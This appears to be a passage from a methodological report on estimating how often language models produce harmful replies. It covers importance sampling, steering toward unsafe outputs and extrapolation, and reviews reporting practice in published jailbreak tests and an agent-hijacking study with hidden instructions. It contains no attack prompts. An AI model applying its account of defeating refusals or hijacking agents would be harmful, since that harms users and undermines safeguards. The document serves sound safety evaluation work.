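The direct way to measure a small p for one prompt is to send the prompt thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* with 313 harmful requests and five open models. They generated one greedy reply to each request and then 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
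|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from judge errors, which add up over 10,000 replies. However, the low figure for Olmo suggests that these errors were very rare, at least on that model's refusals.

Angell and colleagues replace most of this sampling with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample replies from an altered, less safe version of the model and correct for the alteration. If P(reply) is the probability of a reply under the original model and Q(reply) is its probability under the altered one, the estimate from k replies is

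p ≈ (1/k) Σ P(reply)/Q(reply), summed over the harmful replies.

Suppose the altered model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the original model. A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a reply, so together they count as 0.01, and the estimate of p is 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 replies to find one harmful one on average.

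The researchers make the altered version with activation steering. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. Harmful replies stay rare if the steering is too weak, but if it is too strong, the altered model produces replies that the original would almost never write, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a trial run on a tenth of the requests.

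Estimates from 1,000 altered replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct ones. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of harm of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful reply. The evidence is weaker for smaller probabilities, because the comparison relied on 10,000 direct replies per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, these would contain only one harmful reply on average, and the comparison left out requests for which they contained none.

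The method also makes it practical to estimate p for many wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated p was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest paraphrase. These estimates can separate the effect of wording from chance, which Heverin's study of reworded requests could not do. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, so the researchers also sampled replies directly for the paraphrases with the highest estimates, and found harmful ones within fewer attempts.

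Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, earlier applied importance sampling to prompts instead of replies. They estimated how often very small models, with one, two or four layers, would output a particular token under greedy decoding when given random strings of tokens. The true probabilities, which they found by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

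Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates. The alternative was to fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate, which didn't require finding any failures. Wu and Hilton still consider that approach promising because some failures may be too hard to find by searching. They also caution that a single token from a greedy model is far simpler than the long replies that matter for safety.

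Researchers can also adapt other statistical techniques for rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Markov chains, which move step by step towards unusual replies.

### Measuring where failures are common

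Another approach is to measure the failure rate in altered models and extrapolate back to the original. Pernice and Aranguri describe this in a 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled reply). They created a series of intermediate models by blending the token scores of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a version that had the internal direction associated with refusal removed.

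Each blend has a number α, from 0 for the altered model to 1 for the original. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α increased. Suppose the blend at an α of 0.4 complies with a request 10% of the time and the blend at 0.6 complies 1% of the time. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.2, so the forecast for the original model, where α is 1, is 0.01%.

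The researchers tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They used it to predict which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. This tests how well the method ranks requests by risk, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate. The method also outperformed importance sampling, but the version tested sampled straight from the altered model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to keep the altered model close to the original.

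Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, derive the altered model from the safety training itself. They measure how the training changed token probabilities, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction, past those of the original model, until failures are common. They use α = −1 for the model after safety training, α = 0 for the model before it, and positive α for the amplified versions.

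They need to label replies at only one value of α. The share of failures there gives one point on the line, and the failures themselves give its slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so its relative growth is the average relative growth of those probabilities, which the software can calculate from the tokens. If the rate at the measured point α* is P* and the slope of its logarithm is s, the forecast at any other point β is

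P(β) ≈ P* × exp[s(β − α*)].

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 replies (12.1%) were failures at an α of 4.5. If the slope were 1.6, the forecast for the trained model at an α of −1 would be 0.121 × e⁻⁸·⁸, or about 1.8 in 100,000. Small errors in the slope matter over such a long extrapolation. A slope 10% smaller would raise the forecast by a factor of 2.4.

The failures in these tests were security flaws in code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling, including some below one in 10,000. Each measured point needed 1,024 labeled replies, plus a larger number of unlabeled ones to choose α. Short code completions are easier to judge than answers to harmful requests, and the method has not yet been shown to be as accurate on such answers.

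Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same replies. In one coding task, it gave about one-seventieth of the true rate because the amplified model never wrote the faulty programs that accounted for the trained model's failures. Extrapolation gave 1.3 times the true rate. When the amplified model wrote nearly all the relevant programs, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and extrapolation once gave five times the true rate. A tester cannot normally know which situation applies without the extensive direct sampling that both methods are meant to avoid.

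### Who can use these methods?

| Method | What it estimates | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Highest p among many new prompts | Token probabilities, or many replies to each test prompt |
| Angell and colleagues | p for one prompt | The model's weights |
| Pernice and Aranguri | p for one prompt | Token scores from the model and a less safe variant |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | p for one prompt, before and after safety training | Full token probabilities from both versions |

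A developer has everything in the last column, and so do many researchers who work with open models, since they can download the weights and often make a less safe variant themselves. Someone testing a closed chatbot from outside usually sees only the text of its replies, so they can't use any of the methods for a single prompt.

The outsider could still use the sampling version of the forecast by Jones and colleagues, but it requires a large test. Sending 1,000 prompts 100 times each means collecting 100,000 replies, and the company may suspend the account long before then. A hundred replies per prompt are also too few to measure a very small p.

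The forecast also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as those the model will receive in use. Developers can draw test prompts from records of past conversations or from a trial with a limited number of users, but outsiders have to guess what people will ask. Even a developer's records may not represent attackers, who change their prompts once they learn what works.

A company can estimate how often its whole product fails, filters included, by counting only harmful replies that the filters would let through. An outside researcher with an open model's weights can estimate how often the model fails, but not how often a company's filtered version of it would.

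## How do published tests sample, and what should they report?

Published safety tests differ widely in how often they send each prompt, and their reports often omit settings that affect the result. In January 2025, the networking and security company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is the full report on a test that sent ChatGPT the same prompts repeatedly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of an AI agent by CAISI, the AI center at the US standards agency NIST. The table compares these three tests with Larsen's study of small open models, which is reported in far more detail.

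| Test | Prompts | Samples per prompt | Temperature | Seed | Access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, DeepSeek R1 | 50 | Not given | 0 | Not given | Not given | None |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, ChatGPT | 60 | 20 | 1 | Not given | API, with separate conversations in the app | None |
| CAISI, agent running on Claude | 5 malicious tasks | 1, then 25 | Not given | Not given | Simulated work environments | None |
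| Larsen, four open models | 876 | 20 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 | Five at each temperature | Open models | 95% |

Beyer and colleagues found that few research papers on attacks and defenses report uncertainty. One exception was a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, but Beyer and colleagues calculate that its key results would be inconclusive if they rested only on public prompt sets.

### Fifty requests to DeepSeek R1

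Cisco drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench. For each request, a program searched for a way past the model's safeguards, and the researchers counted a success if the program found one. It found one for all 50, so the attack success rate was 100%. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the successes.

Cisco tested R1 with 50 requests, and its program could have tried many prompts for each. Cisco does not say how many, so its 100% result is an ASR@N with an unknown N. Fortune (2025) described the requests as 50 common jailbreak prompts, which makes the test sound like 50 attempts with ready-made tricks.

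Cisco's result is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per request. PAIR, another automated attack, collects up to 60 replies per request, according to Beyer and colleagues. Suppose Cisco's program also made up to 60 attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success. It would then succeed on 99.8% of requests, and on all 50 requests 91% of the time. Cisco's result could therefore come from a model that blocks nine attempts in ten or from one that blocks none.

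Press reports also gave success rates for other models: 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Capacity), and 96% for Llama 3.1 (Futurism). With 50 requests per model, these percentages correspond to the counts below, shown with Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Model | Requests with a successful attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 92.9% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 48 of 50 | 86.3% to 99.5% |
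| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 50 | 22.9% to 50.8% |
| o1 | 13 of 50 | 14.6% to 40.3% |

DeepSeek R1 was clearly easier to attack than Claude or o1 under these conditions, but the test could not distinguish it from Llama 3.1. Only two attacks on those two models failed, both against Llama, and that would happen about a quarter of the time if the models were equally vulnerable. The gap between Claude and o1 is also too small to rank them reliably.

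Cisco chose the requests at random, so the interval for R1 has a clear meaning. The same reasoning applied to HarmBench itself implies that the program would have succeeded on at least 374 of the 400 requests. This is not evidence about a different attack or about the requests that ordinary users send.

The model names Cisco gives leave some doubt about which versions it tested. Its methodology lists "O1-preview", while its results refer to o1. A reader asked in the comments how many parameters the tested version of R1 had. The question was reasonable because Cisco says DeepSeek also used its 671-billion-parameter model to train smaller ones, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

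### Sixty prompts, twenty times each

The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports its sampling more fully. Researchers used chatgpt-4o-latest through ChatGPT's API at a temperature of 1 and labeled all 1,200 responses by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 responses, or 53%, harmful.

The report's appendix shows roughly how the risk was spread over the prompts, which the 53% alone cannot show. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful response in any of their 20 attempts. Those 36 produced harmful responses in 638 of their 720 attempts, or 89%. At least 28 of them must have done so in more than half of their attempts, because otherwise the total could not reach 638.

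The risk was therefore concentrated in certain prompts. Repetition added little, raising the attack success rate from about 53% with one attempt to 60% with 20 (ASR@20). For most of these prompts, a single attempt would have given the same verdict as the majority of 20. The 24 prompts with no harmful responses are less certain, since 20 safe responses leave a 95% upper limit of 14% on each prompt's rate of harmful responses.

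The count by prompt also gives a better estimate of the uncertainty. If the 60 prompts were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin around the 53% would be between 11 and 13 percentage points either way, depending on how the harmful responses were spread among the 36 prompts. For those exact 60 prompts, the margin is less than 1.5 points. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, around three invented teenagers, so the wider margin is only a rough guide to other requests.

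Some of the report's wording obscures these results. One heading says that ChatGPT gave harmful responses to "53% of prompts", when the figure is 53% of responses and 60% of prompts. Another refers to "1,200 prompts", when 1,200 is the number of responses. The foreword calls the harmful outputs "reproducible" and "statistically significant". The data support "reproducible" for most of the 36 prompts, but "statistically significant" means little without a comparison, such as a test of whether the rate exceeds some agreed limit.

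The researchers also tried the prompts in ChatGPT's app, where 45 of 60 led to harmful responses. They suggest that hidden instructions or settings may make the app more compliant than the API. This is possible, but they also worked through the app prompts in long conversations and followed up refusals by saying, for example, that the request was for a presentation. The earlier messages or the follow-ups could explain the higher figure even if the app itself is no more compliant. To isolate the app's effect, they would have had to send each prompt several times through both the app and the API, unchanged and in a new chat each time.

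### Repeated attacks on an agent

CAISI studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI chose five malicious tasks, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to running a harmful program.

The average success rate in CAISI's test was 57%, and it rose to 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, an attack would almost never fail all 25 times. The 80% rate therefore suggests that about a fifth of the attacks had little or no chance of working on any attempt. CAISI reports the percentages without the counts behind them, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

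In a separate experiment, the choice of attack mattered more than repetition. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The team developed the new attacks on some of the agent's tasks and measured their success on others. This is good practice, because the attack that looks best in development may look that way partly by luck, which won't carry over to new tasks.

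A tester with one prompt can follow the same principle. If they reword a request until the model answers, they should send the final wording several more times and count only the new replies. Their estimate should exclude the first answer because they chose the wording for producing it.

CAISI also advises reporting each task separately. An average of 57% gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files, and rates varied widely between tasks.

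### What does official guidance cover?

Governments have begun to publish advice on sampling, but most of it concerns tests of what models can do rather than what they refuse to do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI.

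In July 2026, a group of government AI bodies with ten members, including the US, the UK, the European Union and Japan, built on that draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to run several trials of each test item and to document how many. They should also:

- justify the temperature and other sampling settings, bearing in mind that outputs vary even at temperature 0;
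- record the model version, the company serving it, and whether its safeguards were on;
- keep full logs of both the model's replies and the judge's decisions;
- check an AI judge against human labels on a representative sample;
- report standard errors or intervals.

The guide warns that averaging over trials, taking the majority result, and counting any success each measure something different. ChatGPT's results of 53% and 60% in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test illustrate the difference.

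However, the International Network explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, including refusal testing, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. A quick check of whether a new chatbot refuses a harmful request falls under both exclusions. The advice on repeats and records applies just as well to such a check, but the Network has not yet said how it would adapt the advice.

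Other recent guidance does not fill this gap. NIST illustrated its statistical methods for AI tests with results from 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In November 2026, NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term also used in the new name of NIST's AI center, CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, not how often it refuses.

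The most relevant advice for a quick safety test is in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED). Under its principles, all evaluators, from developers to independent researchers, should make clear whether a result describes a single trial or a user who asks the same question in hundreds of ways. The document also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

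### Describing the product and the settings

A test report should first give the exact model version, the date, and whether the tester used an app or an API. The date is essential when a model name can refer to different versions over time, as "chatgpt-4o-latest" appears to. The report should also mention any second model that handled some of the prompts, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did when it explained that it had sent prompts for images to gpt-image-1.

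The system prompt and other technical settings can change the result as much as a new model version would. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable set-ups. With a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on choices such as conversation formatting and numerical precision. In the one set-up without a system prompt, it was 47%. Testers using an app usually can't see the system prompt, but they can report that, along with whether memory, web search or custom instructions were switched on.

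The report should also give the temperature and any limits on which tokens the software could draw. If users can't set the temperature, the report should list it as "not adjustable" rather than omit it. For a reasoning model, the International Network also asks for the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

Testers should report the seed, if they used one, and whether they reused it for every reply or changed it each time. They should also save the replies, because a seed does not guarantee the same reply on most commercial services.

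Tests should also report the maximum length of a reply. Beyer and colleagues note that this limit affects success rates and that papers have no common standard for it, and they recommend letting the model finish. If the software cuts off a reply early, a judge may miss harmful details that would have come later, or a refusal that follows a compliant opening.

### Accounting for every attempt

Readers of a one-shot test most need to know how many samples the tester took per prompt. Testers should also report whether each attempt began in a new conversation. They should give the planned number of samples if they fixed one in advance, or say if they stopped after a harmful reply or when time ran out, because the stopping rule affects how readers should estimate the rate of harmful replies.

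Trial runs are easy to forget. The International Network recommends labeling every log as a debugging, development or final run. It also suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five items for early exploration, about 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Someone reporting on a single request can't divide it this way, but can disclose the earlier attempts and leave them out of the final count.

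The guide's glossary goes further and describes preregistration as best practice. An evaluator who preregisters writes down the aims and methods and has them approved before collecting any data. For a quick test, a short version could be enough: before starting, the tester emails an editor the exact prompt, the number of attempts and the definition of a harmful reply. This would take little effort and make it much harder to change any of them after seeing the replies.

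Readers also need to know who or what labeled the replies. For an AI judge, ISED asks for the model version and instructions. The judge's temperature matters too, since a judge that samples at random can change its verdict on the same reply. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that the measured success rate of a particular attack could differ by up to 25% between them. They recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defense check about 100 labels by hand. That would reveal frequent errors, but not the rare ones that can distort a result based on many attempts.

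Results are more useful as counts than as percentages. A reader can calculate any interval from "6 of 20", while "30%" could mean 3 of 10 or 300 of 1,000. The tester should publish the count for each prompt. The most informative fact in the ChatGPT test, that 24 prompts never produced a harmful response, appears only in the appendix, and a full list of counts would have let readers calculate the margin of error exactly. The tester should also report the interval, how it was calculated, and whether it applies to the tested prompts or to a wider group.

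ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflict of interest. An evaluator may be a campaign group with a cause to promote or a developer with a product to defend. Cisco ended its summary by stressing the importance of third-party protective software, and described its method as similar to one in its own security product. Cisco's commercial interest doesn't make its result wrong, but readers should know about it.

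Safety can be a good reason to withhold some details. ISED advises against publishing adversarial techniques that would help people misuse a model, and suggests sharing them securely with developers or government bodies instead. Safety seldom justifies omitting the sampling details, because a tester can keep a dangerous prompt secret and still publish the model version, temperature, number of attempts and number of harmful replies.

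### Is repetition too expensive?

Most of the items above cost nothing to report, because the tester already knows them or can write them down during the test. The objection about cost applies mainly to collecting and labeling more replies.

Collecting repeated replies through an API is usually cheap. Cisco said its assessment cost less than $50 in total, even though it involved an automated search on each of 50 requests. Suppose a model costs $50 per million output tokens and each reply has 500 tokens. One reply then costs 2.5 cents, and repeating 60 prompts 20 times each would cost $30. If the model also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the total would be $330, which might be too much for a student but probably not for a newspaper or a company.

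Sampling more replies adds little computation to a sophisticated attack. GCG, a well-known attack, searches for a string of text to add to a request. Beyer and colleagues estimate that with its usual settings it runs the model about 256,000 times for each request. Researchers then often test the finished prompt with a single reply. Twenty replies of 500 tokens each would take about 10,000 runs, one for each token, or about 4% of the number used in the search.

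People's time is the larger burden. If reading and labeling a reply takes a minute, 1,200 replies take 20 hours, and a second reader adds more. Few quick tests are that large. Sending each of the seven requests in the Grok 4 test 20 times would have produced 140 replies, which would take a little over two hours to read and label. Someone copying prompts into an app by hand would need longer and might reach a usage limit first. In that case, even five attempts at the most important request, with all five results reported, would be far more informative than one.

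Beyer and colleagues present a more serious argument for small tests, although they favor larger ones. Small tests let researchers try more ideas, and when the difference is large, a few prompts are enough to show it. The DeepSeek result supports this, because 50 requests clearly separated R1 from o1. But they point out that small, inconsistent tests create extra work for other researchers. Someone comparing a new method with an old one may have to rerun the old one if its paper used an unusual set of prompts or did not explain how the prompts were chosen.

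The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and says it is still an open question which of its practices they should prioritize. For a quick test, a full record of the attempts seems the best place to start, because it is free and readers can allow for a small sample only if they know its size. Any remaining budget should go to repeating the same request if the claim is about that request, and to testing more requests if the claim is about the model in general.

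### Rewriting a one-shot claim

Suppose the first reporter in the opening example, who received the phishing email on the only attempt, has drafted this sentence:

> The new Model X helps fraudsters steal bank passwords.

Before publishing, the reporter decides to repeat the request and record the details. The model and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model X, version 2.1, May 4, 2026 |
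| Access | Developer's API, no system prompt, standard filters on |
| Temperature and seed | Temperature not adjustable, no seed available |
| Samples | 20 of one prompt, each in a new conversation |
| Other attempts | The first attempt, which produced the email and prompted the test, not counted |
| Stopping rule | 20 attempts, fixed in advance |
| Judge | Two reporters, who labeled the replies separately and agreed on all 20 |
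| Result | 6 harmful replies and 14 refusals |
| Rate | 30%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 11.9% to 54.3% |

The reporter can now write:

> When we asked Model X 20 times for an email to trick bank customers into revealing their passwords, it wrote the email six times and refused 14 times. We used version 2.1 through the developer's API on May 4. The results suggest that the model complies with this request between 12% and 54% of the time. We did not test other requests.

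The new version is longer, but it fits in a news story, and the table can go in a note below. The headline could be "New chatbot wrote a phishing email in 6 of 20 attempts". The reporter could also explain that, at 30% per attempt, someone who asked five times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one email. The ends of the interval would put that chance between 47% and 98%.

Suppose the reporter also sends the request 20 times to a rival, Model Y, which writes the email twice. If the two models had the same rate, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such tests, so the result doesn't establish that Model X is three times as likely to help a fraudster. A careful reporter would write, "Model Y wrote the email in 2 of 20 attempts, but the difference could be due to chance."
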